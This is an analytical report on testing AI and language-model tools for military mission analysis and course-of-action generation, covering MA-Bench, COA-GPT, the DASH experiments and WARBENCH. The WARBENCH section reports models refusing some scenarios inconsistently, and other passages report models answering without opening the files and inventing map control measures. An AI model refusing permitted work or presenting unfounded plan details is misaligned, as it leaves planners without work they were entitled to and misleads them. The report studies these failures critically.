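To check the judge, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four planners with joint military education credentials to grade the same 190 items across ten briefs. The planners often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They split two against two on 26 items. The model judge agreed with the majority on 78% of the other 164, and counting it as a fifth planner changed the panel's kappa only slightly, to 0.41.

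So the judge agrees with the planners about as well as they agree with each other, which is a modest standard. Whether a brief meets a given requirement is often debatable, but averages over hundreds of requirements are steadier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the briefs again, it ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their absolute scores depended more on the judge. On a shared sample, Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra 0.64 where GPT-5.6 had given it 0.53, and it scored every other model higher too. The top model's 62% is therefore best read as the score from one fairly strict grader.

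The figure of four wrong moves per brief is the least certain result and could be far off. On 22 items about critical mistakes, the judge marked the mistake as present in 45% of cases, while a majority of planners did so in only 9%. The planners' notes indicate that some of this disagreement arose because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present.

A bigger limitation is that no people wrote briefs for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one, and that they used their experts' time on the requirements instead. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 62% is a good score, since a human staff held to 3,000 words might do better or worse. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown a higher score means a better mission analysis. To test that, experts would have to read whole briefs alongside the packets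 and judge them as a commander would.

Three of the four authors work for Scale AI, the main contractor for Thunderforge, and the fourth works for Data Machines. Scale has a commercial interest in how buyers see this kind of work. Low scores for models given a single prompt could make a multi-agent system look more necessary, though MA-Bench reports no results for Thunderforge or any other such system. But the study's packets, requirements, briefs and individual verdicts are all public, so a competitor or a skeptical officer can grade the briefs again.

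### The staff college experiment

In an experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, fourteen students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way while two others did the same with AI agents. Weist and Kepley (2026) describe the experiment in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*. Weist teaches at the college, and Kepley was a student there.

The two students built their agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform, using models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is considerably older than the models in MA-Bench. One agent read all the documents and listed tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks. Another worked only on intelligence, using the order, its intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. A third combined their results into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing options. The students later added a fourth agent to write the slides. It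 had no access to the original documents, so it could not add anything the others had missed.

The human staff took about five hours and the pair took two, half of which went into setting up the agents. In person-hours, that is about 70 against 4. The two totals may not cover the same work, because the human figure includes a rehearsal, while Weist and Kepley mention neither a rehearsal nor any time for checking the agents' brief against the order. The human stages they list also add up to five and a half hours rather than five. A team that already had its agents would save some of the setup time.

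Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief at 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% when they excluded slides that relied heavily on graphics. The agents could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but couldn't draw the maps, so the intelligence section scored only 30%. The brief also lacked risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame this on gaps in the instructions, although they list risks among the first agent's tasks.

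On this scale, 100% means an exact match with the human staff's products, so a score can't show that the agents did better than the students. If the students at the port forget the ban on crossing the border and the agents include it, the agents' brief is better but matches the students' less closely. If both omit the ban, the omission counts as a match. A score of 60% can therefore mean that the agents missed two-fifths of what mattered, or that they sometimes differed from the students and were right. Weist and Kepley do consider the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students', but the percentage doesn't measure this. They don't explain who assigned the percentages or how.

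A fairer comparison would grade both briefs against a list of requirements drawn up beforehand, as MA-Bench does, with graders who don't know which team wrote which. It would also need more teams. The experiment compared one group with one pair, so a slow group or an unusually skilled pair could account for much of the difference in time. The pair was also smaller than the group, so it's hard to separate the effect of the agents from the effect of having fewer people to coordinate.

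A single run can still show that something is possible. Here, two students using fairly old models took two hours to produce a text brief that resembled the work of fourteen people. The run also exposed practical faults, such as the missing maps, that other users of the same tools should expect. One run can't show how much time a typical staff would save or whether the resulting plans would be better.

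Weist and Kepley also discuss a drawback that their percentages don't measure. When fourteen officers write an analysis together, they argue about priorities, and critics worry that a coherent machine-written draft hides the disagreements those arguments would reveal. Weist and Kepley answer that careful human review and training reduce this risk, which may be true, but their experiment didn't test it.

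### The claim that teams finished 36% faster

Scale's marketing for Thunderforge includes a more impressive result. *Media Monitor*, summarizing a Breaking Defense item about a Scale eBook, reports that "a leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams. The teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. If that is accurate, the test had the comparison that the Hermes trial lacked and was probably better designed than the staff college experiment.

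The original evaluation does not appear to be public. The figure appears only in promotional material from Scale, the vendor, and in accounts of it. None of these sources names the research organization that ran the test or gives the number of teams, the planners' experience, the task or the method for judging quality. *Media Monitor* mentions Thunderforge in the same item but doesn't state that the tested teams used it.

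Even the meaning of the 36% figure is unclear. If a mission analysis normally takes ten hours, a 36% cut in time reduces it to 6.4 hours, while a 36% increase in speed reduces it to about 7.4. It also matters whether the measured time included officers checking the draft, since a team can save a lot of time by checking less.

In its advertisement for the eBook, Scale AI stretches the claim further, promising to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%", which covers far more than mission analysis. Suppose planning for the port takes forty hours, ten of them for mission analysis. Cutting mission analysis by 36% would save 3.6 hours, or 9% of the total. To save 36% of the total, the software would need similar gains in developing options, wargaming them and writing the order, and the reported test covers none of these steps.

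In *Agentic Warfare*, a policy brief from June 2026, Scale AI itself wrote that experiments with AI in wargaming had produced "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. It urged the Pentagon to compare staffs with and without AI agents in every major wargame that uses AI, and to measure planning speed, the quality of courses of action and how well staffs identify risks. The 36% test may have come after the brief, or it may be one of the few comparisons that already existed. Publishing the test would let planners check whether the faster teams also left more out.

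## How a language model generates courses of action

After the commander approves the mission statement, the staff develops options for carrying it out. Much of a mission analysis comes from documents that other people wrote, but a course of action has to assign specific units to locations at set times. The order from higher headquarters seldom includes those locations.

COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, is one of the best-documented systems that use a language model to generate courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) prints the system's prompts in full, so anyone can see what goes into the model and what comes out.

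### From the mission text to a plan

The first version of COA-GPT ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, without further training. The researchers added information about military planning only through the prompt.

The prompt begins with the same text for every mission. This text gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and supplies five sentences of doctrine, which list six forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and infiltration, along with four offensive and three defensive tasks. The doctrine doesn't define any of these terms, so the model has to rely on its training for what an envelopment is. The prompt then allows two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy on the way, and the other sends a unit after a specific enemy unit. Every friendly unit must get a command.

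The rest of the prompt describes the mission. In the published test, a US task force had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt gave the coordinates of the objective and four bridges, then listed the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. A second version of COA-GPT, built on a GPT-4 model that accepts images, also received a satellite picture with the units marked on it.

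The model had to return the plan as JSON, a text format with labeled items that other programs can read. A plan consisted of a name, an overview and one command for each unit. The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening criteria. The same model wrote both the plan and the argument that it met these criteria, and nothing else in the system checked the argument. The printed prompt asked for only one plan at a time, so the model had no other plan to distinguish it from. The prompt replaced the fifth criterion, completeness, with a rule that every unit must have a command. A plan for the port could follow this rule without assigning anyone to bring out the last soldiers.

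A much shortened input for the port evacuation, with invented positions in kilometers, could look like this:

```
Mission: move 600 residents to the ship within 72 hours; do not cross the border
Places: ship (0, 0), sports field (12, 5), harbor (10, 2), hill (13, 7)
Friendly: helicopters (8, twenty seats each), boats, A Company, B Company; all at (0, 0)
Hostile: mortar team (19, 15)
Commands: shuttle(unit, x, y), guard(unit, x, y), wait(unit, x, y)
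```

The model might return this plan:

```
"name": "Dawn Lift"
"overview": "Helicopters fly the residents from the sports field to the ship.
   Feasible: four trips carry 600 people. If the armed group crosses
   Phase Line Amber, the boats take over from the harbor."
"tasks":
   "shuttle(helicopters, 12, 5)"
   "guard(A Company, 12, 5)"
   "wait(B Company, 0, 0)"
   "wait(boats, 10, 2)"
```

The plan uses only permitted commands, gives every unit a command and gets the number of trips right. But it leaves the hill empty and depends on Phase Line Amber, which does not appear in the input.

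COA-GPT next draws the plan as arrows on a map, with a short summary, and the commander can type a correction. If the commander writes "put B Company on the hill before the first flight", the model generates a new plan in which B Company's line is "guard(B Company, 13, 7)". The model rewrites the whole plan each time, so it can also change lines the commander had already accepted, and an officer has to reread every line. When the commander is satisfied, a program converts each line into an instruction for a unit in a simulator. Goecks and Waytowich report that the model writes a plan in seconds and that a commander can reach a final version in a few minutes.

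In this workflow, the simulation runs after the commander has approved the plan, whereas in doctrine the staff wargames the options before the commander chooses one. A staff that used COA-GPT to compare options would have to simulate each of them first.

### The StarCraft II test

Goecks and Waytowich evaluated COA-GPT on a single scenario, Operation TigerClaw, in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The game's siege tanks represented Abrams tanks, with their speed, range and damage adjusted accordingly. The friendly side had 16 units, nine of them armor, against 17 enemy units.

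The researchers compared COA-GPT with software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a scenario many times and gradually chooses more of the actions that earn points. The strongest of these programs started from one human demonstration and then trained on 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times. The researchers tested six versions of COA-GPT, with or without the image and with zero, one or two rounds of human feedback. The model wrote five plans for each version, and the researchers ran each plan ten times, for a total of 50 runs per version. The game involves little chance, so repeated runs of the same plan add little information.

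A side earned 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 points for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. Without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the trained programs, while the version with the image only equaled them. Feedback raised the averages and made the scores more consistent. The best version came within 3.4% of the human expert's average.

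COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the trained programs or the human, though it destroyed about as many enemy units as the programs. The human lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because each unit got one command at the start and followed it to the end, whereas the human and the trained programs could react throughout the battle. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the test compared two different tasks, since the human was both planning and fighting while the model was only planning.

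Plans with different losses can also receive the same score. A plan that gets ten units across, destroys fifteen enemy units and loses eight scores 100 + 150 − 80 = 170. One that gets eight across, destroys thirteen and loses four scores 80 + 130 − 40 = 170. A commander would hardly call them equal, since the first loses twice as many crews.

The results with feedback are weaker evidence of the model's planning than they appear, because the researchers supplied much of the plan. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every plan the same two corrections. The first sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout alone to one bridge and told the model to split the remaining units into two groups, one against each of the enemy's two artillery units. Together, the corrections set the tasks of all 16 units, except for how to divide thirteen of them between the two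 artillery targets. The final scores show that the model could follow instructions, which is useful in a staff assistant. The text-only result without feedback is better evidence of the model's planning.

That result shows that a general-purpose model with a page of instructions could turn a written mission and a list of coordinates into commands good enough to beat software trained on thousands of runs of the scenario. The model could also handle new forces or terrain without retraining.

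Winning is much weaker evidence of how a plan would do in a war. The enemy ground units moved to fixed positions around three crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while their aircraft flew a set patrol. A real enemy who saw an entire task force heading for one bridge would probably move. The model was also given the position of every enemy unit, which no intelligence officer has. The commands could not include a time, so COA-GPT's output lacked the "when" of a course of action. It could not hold B Company back until the helicopters had left, or plan a fallback for later in the day.

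### Drawing the commander's intent

Since then the laboratory has changed how people direct the system. From 17 to 29 July 2026 it tried COA-GPT at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels of command can now steer AI agents, for example by drawing on a shared map. The company Hyssos Tech helped supply the interface. Researchers can also swap the system's components to try a new AI capability without rebuilding the rest.

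A drawing removes some of the ambiguity in typed feedback. "Cover the high ground near the field" could refer to several hills, and it leaves out which way the soldiers should face. An arrow ending on one hill gives the software coordinates. When several headquarters draw on the same map, each can also see what the others have asked for. The drawing doesn't show whether the company can climb the hill in time, so something else has to check the route.

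The laboratory published its account five days before the exercise ended and gave no results, so the 2024 scores remain the main published measure of the system. Those scores come from a much older model with a different interface. The laboratory says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but that can only be the time it takes to write a draft. It describes COA-GPT as a testbed, and one of its next research questions is how such software changes the duties of a planning staff.

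### A different technique for each stage

The 2024 version of COA-GPT used one model to interpret the mission, terrain and enemy and to place the units. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that splits this work by doctrinal stage. A language model reads the order and extracts its tasks and purpose. Map software overlays high ground, rivers, roads and obstacles and adds the weather. Another kind of AI, trained on the enemy's doctrine, estimates where unseen units probably are, such as artillery behind a ridge. A simulation then plays each friendly course of action against the enemy's most likely one and estimates the chance of success and the expected losses.

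Splitting the work makes mistakes easier to trace. If a plan sends trucks across a river where there is no bridge, the staff can check the map layer to see whether the map was wrong or the planner ignored it. The design also uses solid lines for observed enemy units and dashed lines for estimated ones, which would make it harder to mistake an assumption for a fact.

Park and colleagues have not yet tested the architecture. They also claim too confidently that current AI can generate all possible courses of action from data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. For anything larger than a very small problem, no software could list them all, let alone simulate them.

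### Searching for options by simulation

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast the number of options grows. The researchers, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, studied how a battalion could stop an enemy force advancing across Rådmansö, a peninsula in central Sweden. They marked 14 places where fighting could occur. Sixteen platoons can be positioned among those places in up to 14¹⁶, or about two quintillion, ways.

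Their software uses no language model. It starts with 256 placements chosen to cover the range of possibilities and simulates each one. It takes driving distances from a mapping tool and assumes that the defenders travel at 30 km/h. When two sides meet, US Army tables give the losses for that ratio of forces and type of attack. The software makes new placements by moving a platoon or combining two good placements, simulates them, and keeps the best 256 after each round. With ten platoons, it examined about 4,500 placements in under eight minutes on twelve processor cores. In this scenario, the defenders needed at least seven platoons to stop the attack.

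The software ranks each placement by a value that it tries to make as low as possible:

X = 1.1*R* − 0.2*B*

*R* is the enemy strength left at the end, which could break through, and *B* is the defenders' remaining strength. The ratio of the weights, 1.1 to 0.2, means the software will trade up to 5.5 units of the defenders' strength to remove one unit of the enemy's. The programmers therefore judged acceptability in advance by setting these weights, which are like those in a decision matrix.

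Schubert and colleagues also addressed how to keep the options distinct, which COA-GPT left to the model's own description. The best placements tend to be near copies of one another, so the software groups those with similar positions and results and shows the best from each group. For seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning placement. The grouping gives an officer a real choice, but it measures difference by where platoons stand, and plans can also differ substantively in other ways.

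The method's strength is that it calculates an arrival time and a result for every option. These are only as good as the simulation, which ignores terrain, weather and fuel and moves the enemy along fixed routes. The search is also limited to the kinds of options its programmers included. It can place platoons in fourteen locations, but it can't suggest taking the residents out by boat unless boats are in the program. A language model can suggest this because its training data includes accounts of evacuations by sea.

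Search can also fail on a small problem if the scoring is poor. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) connected a simulator to the Tactical Assault Kit, a planning app that US forces already use. A leader can draw a route in the app and have a simulated squad walk it to estimate the travel time and the ranges at which shooting would start. Corbett then used reinforcement learning to find a plan for one squad of about ten soldiers attacking another. On a gaming computer that cost up to $5,000, the search settled on a solution in 3.8 hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit, but the squad never destroyed the enemy, and four variations also failed.

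Corbett thinks the search settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring may also have contributed by giving the program little incentive to attack. In the basic version, the squad averaged 7.75 points without killing anyone, and apart from kills, the only listed way to earn points was to move closer to the enemy. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier. Corbett now wants to start the search from the leader's own plan and improve it, so that the software doesn't wander at random across the training area, but this version is still untested.

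### Adding calculation to a language model

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, combines a language model, which can suggest unusual options, with a simulation, which can test them. It plans simulated air attacks on a defended command center. One agent proposes routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time for each, and a third writes a timed list of actions for every aircraft. An ordinary program then checks the list against fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If the list breaks a rule, the program sends the violation back to the third agent, which repairs the plan. Finally, a simulator runs the plan against an opponent that predicts where the important aircraft are heading.

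In one comparison against a simpler opponent, plans that a single model wrote in one step succeeded 72% of the time, while plans from the full set of agents succeeded 86% of the time and reduced average aircraft losses from 2.28 to 1.33. Against the predictive opponent, the agents' plans succeeded 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues also removed each of the three agents in turn, and performance fell most without the one that looks for routes. They did not test the system without its rule checker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking.

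The simulation exposed a weakness in one of seven plans. A language model that ranked the plans from their text put this one fourth, but the simulator put it sixth because it involved flying into the defenders' predicted fire. Human experts had also ranked it sixth. The simulated battles were two-dimensional and lasted at most twenty seconds, so the simulator's ranking is for a small, simplified fight.

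The port plan shows what a rule checker could add. Suppose a helicopter needs 45 minutes for a round trip, including loading, so four trips take three hours. The mortar team is 10 kilometers from the hill and walks at 5 km/h, so it arrives after two hours, when the helicopters have completed two trips and 280 people are still ashore. The officers in the earlier wargame found this problem by talking through the moves, but a few lines of code could have found it before the commander saw the plan. Similar code could check fuel. If a helicopter can make three round trips on a full tank, it must refuel before the fourth, and a half-hour stop extends the airlift to three and a half hours.

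A language model can also do this arithmetic, but a rule checker does it the same way for every plan, even if no one requests it. The checker's result still depends on inputs such as the mortar team's assumed walking speed. At 3 km/h, the team would arrive too late to stop the airlift.

### Where generation breaks down

Missing data is the most basic problem, because the model will usually write a plan anyway. COA-GPT's template has no field for listing missing information and no way to report that the mission is impossible. If nobody has reported the mortar team, it won't be in the input, and the plan for the sports field will still look complete. A checker won't flag the omission either, because it has no arrival time to calculate.

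Sometimes a model doesn't open the files that contain the information it needs. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test that both creators of COA-GPT helped write, gave models 60 questions about a folder of orders, spreadsheets and course-of-action maps. The best of four models, GPT-4o, answered 58.3% correctly. It got 15 of 20 questions right when the answer required several sources, but only 8 of 20 when it required one. On questions that seemed easy, the models often answered from memory without opening the files. The scores are a poor guide to current ability because the models were old by late 2026 and a limit of ten steps per question badly hurt the wordier ones. It is still worth checking whether a model skipped the files, which can be done with a log of the files it opened.

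Language models have improved at some geographic tasks but remain weak at others. The Hermes team found in 2023 that language models tended to get distances wrong. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested fourteen later models without tools, and GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on straight-line distances between coordinates. But the best model named the town at a given coordinate only 23% of the time, and wrong answers were often a better-known city in the right country or region. On average, the models named 14.7% of places correctly in North America but only 2.6% in South Asia and 3.8% in East Asia, a serious gap for a command that plans for a war in the Pacific.

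A plan can therefore give the correct distance to the wrong town. Software that looks up place names would prevent most such errors, but a straight-line distance still doesn't account for cliffs or missing bridges. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, kept language models out of this step because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

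Models can also invent control measures, which are the lines, points and boundaries that officers put on a map to coordinate units. "Phase Line Amber", for example, sounds normal because real orders often use phase lines, but the helicopter and boat crews have no shared line by that name on their maps. Each group may guess a different line, so the boats may not come when the helicopters stop.

The COA-GPT results don't include a count of such inventions. The nearest evidence is a pair of errors in the researchers' own prompt. Its sample plan uses a command called "move_unit", which isn't one of the two permitted commands, and gives an aviation unit an order with an infantry unit's number. A model that copies the sample could repeat both errors. A program that accepts only listed commands would reject the first. The second uses a permitted command and a plausible unit number, so the program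 also has to compare the number with the unit. Software can check names in the same way, by comparing every phase line in a plan with those on the map, provided the plan puts them in labeled fields. In the port plan, Phase Line Amber appears only in the overview, which the commander reads but the simulator ignores.

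## Tests of the quality of machine-made options

COA-GPT's simulated battles measured how well its plans did against a scripted enemy. The US Air Force has compared AI tools directly with military crews, giving both similar problems and checking how many of their options would work. It ran three such experiments in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The crews were mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and assign them to tasks.

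### The first two DASH experiments

DASH 1, held in April 2025, tested software that works out which actions a crew could take toward something on the battlefield, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software during the event. American and Canadian battle managers went through one scenario without it and then a similar one with it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The crews always used the software second, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

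DASH 2, in July, had a narrower task: choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a known target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the series, said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference per option. But Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, put the gain at "sixteen-fold" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the work.

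Claude added that some of the machine's options were not viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day, when cloud can hide the heat the weapon detects. In this case the software had left out a relevant fact rather than invented one, despite the article's headline. Omitting relevant facts was also the most common kind of failure in MA-Bench.

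The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* sounds more favorable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because at the same error rate, a larger set of options contains more bad ones. If 30% of options fail regardless of who writes them, a crew's three options would include about one bad one, and the software's ten would include about three.

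Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid. The software ranked its recommendations so that nobody had to read all 300, so the quality of the first few matters more than the average. The Air Force has not published a separate figure for the top-ranked options.

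### DASH 3

The third experiment, in September 2025, came closer to planning. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to combine several actions and kinds of forces, for example to reroute aircraft from a damaged base or protect a Navy ship adrift. Henley's official account from January 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software generated options in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's options.

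Ohlund qualified this comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and given the crews an hour to solve them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations best. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience in electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages that included the commander's intent and tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The people often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

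The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem. It better indicates how a crew would do when it has to learn new material quickly, which also happens in war. In that situation, software that retains every line of a table has an advantage.

The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts so that the software could use them. In a crisis, somebody would have to do that work before the one-minute run could start. The 97% score therefore reflects both the software and the preparation its developers had time to do.

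Reporting only the best of six companies' tools probably also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose all six are equally good, each producing a valid option 90% of the time, and the testers score 30 options from each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one tool will, by luck, get 29 or more right, a score of about 97% or higher. The Air Force has not said how many options it scored or how the other tools did. Luck could explain part of the gap between 97% and 48%, but not plausibly all of it.

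DASH 3 didn't fully test whether developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH 2. Because of limits in the simulation, staff introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", meaning they were a good start but needed more work.

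Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software completed each step correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent, about a third of its plans would contain at least one error. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

The Air Force has continued the series without publishing comparable scores. In May 2026 it tested several tools together, and DefenseScoop quotes the service as saying the analysis was "ongoing" but early trends resembled the previous results. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported on another round in September. Henley's official account of that round, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no validity figures. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect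 answer. Such problems are closer to real planning, but their answers will be harder to score as valid or invalid.

### Bad options in a long menu

A commander who receives ten options needs to know how likely it is that one of them is bad. If each option is valid with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the chance that a menu of *n* options contains at least one bad one is

1 − *p*ⁿ

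If each option has a 97% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of ten is invalid is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. At 70% validity, it is 97%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the options are independent, so the table also shows the opposite extreme, in which all ten are good or bad together because they share the same possible fault.

| Validity of each option | Average number of bad options in ten | Chance of at least one bad option, independent errors | Chance of at least one bad option, one shared fault |
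|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 | 26% | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 70% | 3 | 97% | 30% |

Real menus probably fall between the last two columns. In DASH 2, one change to an algorithm would have removed about two-thirds or more of one tool's bad recommendations, which suggests that many of them had the same cause. For example, a tool that does not account for cloud cover may recommend infrared weapons throughout the list.

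When options share a fault, fewer sets contain a bad option, but in those that do, every option is bad. If each option has a 70% chance of being valid, a set of ten almost certainly includes a valid one when errors are independent, but has a 30% chance of including none when all errors come from one shared fault. Comparing the options with each other won't reveal the fault. If a tool leaves out refueling time for the helicopters at the port, every version of the airlift looks half an hour faster than it is, and the ranking among them may not change.

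A short list of human-written options can also contain bad ones. If each of three options has the crews' 48% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is bad. But a short list takes less time to check. If an officer needs five minutes to check an option properly, ten machine-made options take 50 minutes to check, however quickly the software wrote them. Three human options take 16 minutes to write and 15 to check, or 31 minutes in all. Using the software is faster only if the staff checks fewer options, checks each one faster or has software do some of the checking.

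### Tactical problems and campaign plans

The Air Force kept the companies in the DASH experiments anonymous, and it is not publicly known which tools used language models. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH 1 tools as "agentic AI", which need not mean a language model. One company, Raft, has identified itself as a participant. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, one of its two platforms included large language models, while the other acted as the "decision engine". For DASH 3, Ohlund mentioned the risks of language models without saying which tools relied on them. Some of the tools probably used language models, but an ordinary algorithm could also have produced the options, especially in DASH 2, where the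 task was to match items on two lists. The results are evidence about AI planning tools in general, and only indirectly about language models.

The problems were also tactical. In the port evacuation, a DASH-style problem would be to work out which aircraft can stop the mortar team before it reaches the hill. The answer depends on ranges, fuel, weapons and arrival times, most of which are in a table. Choosing between COA A and COA B takes more judgment.

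A campaign plan differs even more from the tasks in these experiments, because its success can depend on things an evaluator can't look up in a 20-page briefing, such as whether an ally opens its bases or how the enemy changes its own plan in response. An evaluator can quickly reject an option that uses an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, but experienced planners may disagree for years about whether a blockade would have worked.

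Some of the DASH results should still carry over to campaign planning, because campaigns contain many smaller problems of the kind the tools solved, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or finding tankers for a strike. If software solves these quickly and reliably, a staff can examine more versions of its main idea. The experiments don't show that the software can supply the main idea, or that 97% of its campaign plans would be sound.

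### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The models had to write a course of action for each scenario. Three were leading commercial models, three were large models with downloadable weights, and three were small enough to run on a gaming laptop.

Li and colleagues score each plan's tactics out of ten, then convert the score to a scale from 0 to 1. A plan can earn three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning suitable forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. A separate legal score measures how often the model respected a limit under the law of armed conflict, such as the protection of hospitals. The legal score covers part of the doctrinal test of acceptability, for which the Air Force published no separate DASH results.

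Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average tactical score of 0.84 and legal compliance of 92%. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, had the lowest legal compliance, at 31%. Even 92% compliance leaves a serious risk, because one plan may involve several legal limits. If each plan involved three limits and errors were independent, about 22% of plans would break at least one.

All the models did worse in cities and mountains and against much larger or smaller forces. Claude scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong a word for the best models. No human planners took the test, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from weaknesses in the models and how much from harder problems.

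The results on poor intelligence are more worrying. When Li and colleagues removed 40% of the information, Claude's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and at 60% it fell to 0.52. Contradictory reports did more damage, lowering the score to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the information. Models tended to use one report and ignore the other, but a staff would want to know that the two disagreed. If one report puts the mortar team two hours from the hill and another puts it five hours away, a plan that uses the second without mentioning the first hides the main risk of the airlift.

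One sample plan, from DeepSeek-V3.2, was fluent but flawed. In the scenario, rebels held a six-story building overlooking a government force's supply road, next to a hospital sheltering more than 800 wounded civilians. The model proposed a fake radio message warning the rebels of a helicopter attack, although a dust storm had grounded the helicopters and the rebels could see the storm. The plan called for protecting the hospital but also for snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. By Li and colleagues' reading, some of those vehicles were in the courtyard beside the hospital. The plan also committed all of the roughly 400 available infantry to the road, leaving none to hold the presidential palace they were defending.

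Asking models to reason before answering raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that could do so, but raised tactical scores by only 0.02. Refusal rates were a poor indicator of legal compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice Claude's rate, but had a lower compliance score. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the scenarios involved similar violence.

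The grading has weaknesses. The three language models that scored the plans were also among the nine being tested. Experts in military law wrote the checklists, including those for tactics, where experienced planners might have set different priorities. In a check on 27 scenarios, five candidate judges agreed with human experts on legal violations an average of 89% of the time with the checklists and 71% without them. This result supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones.

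WARBENCH doesn't test campaign planning either. Li and colleagues reduced each war that was very large or lasted for years to a single local engagement. Each model wrote only one plan per scenario, so the scores don't measure whether it could have offered a commander a real alternative.

### Whether ten options are ten choices

Valid options can still fail the doctrinal test of being distinguishable. Suppose software plans the airlift from three possible fields, at four starting times and along five routes. It can report 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 options, but all of them are versions of COA A. The DASH totals may include many such variations. Ohlund's own example of multiple options was a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each needing different support. Those differences matter to the crew, but every option the commander receives still involves sending a bomber.

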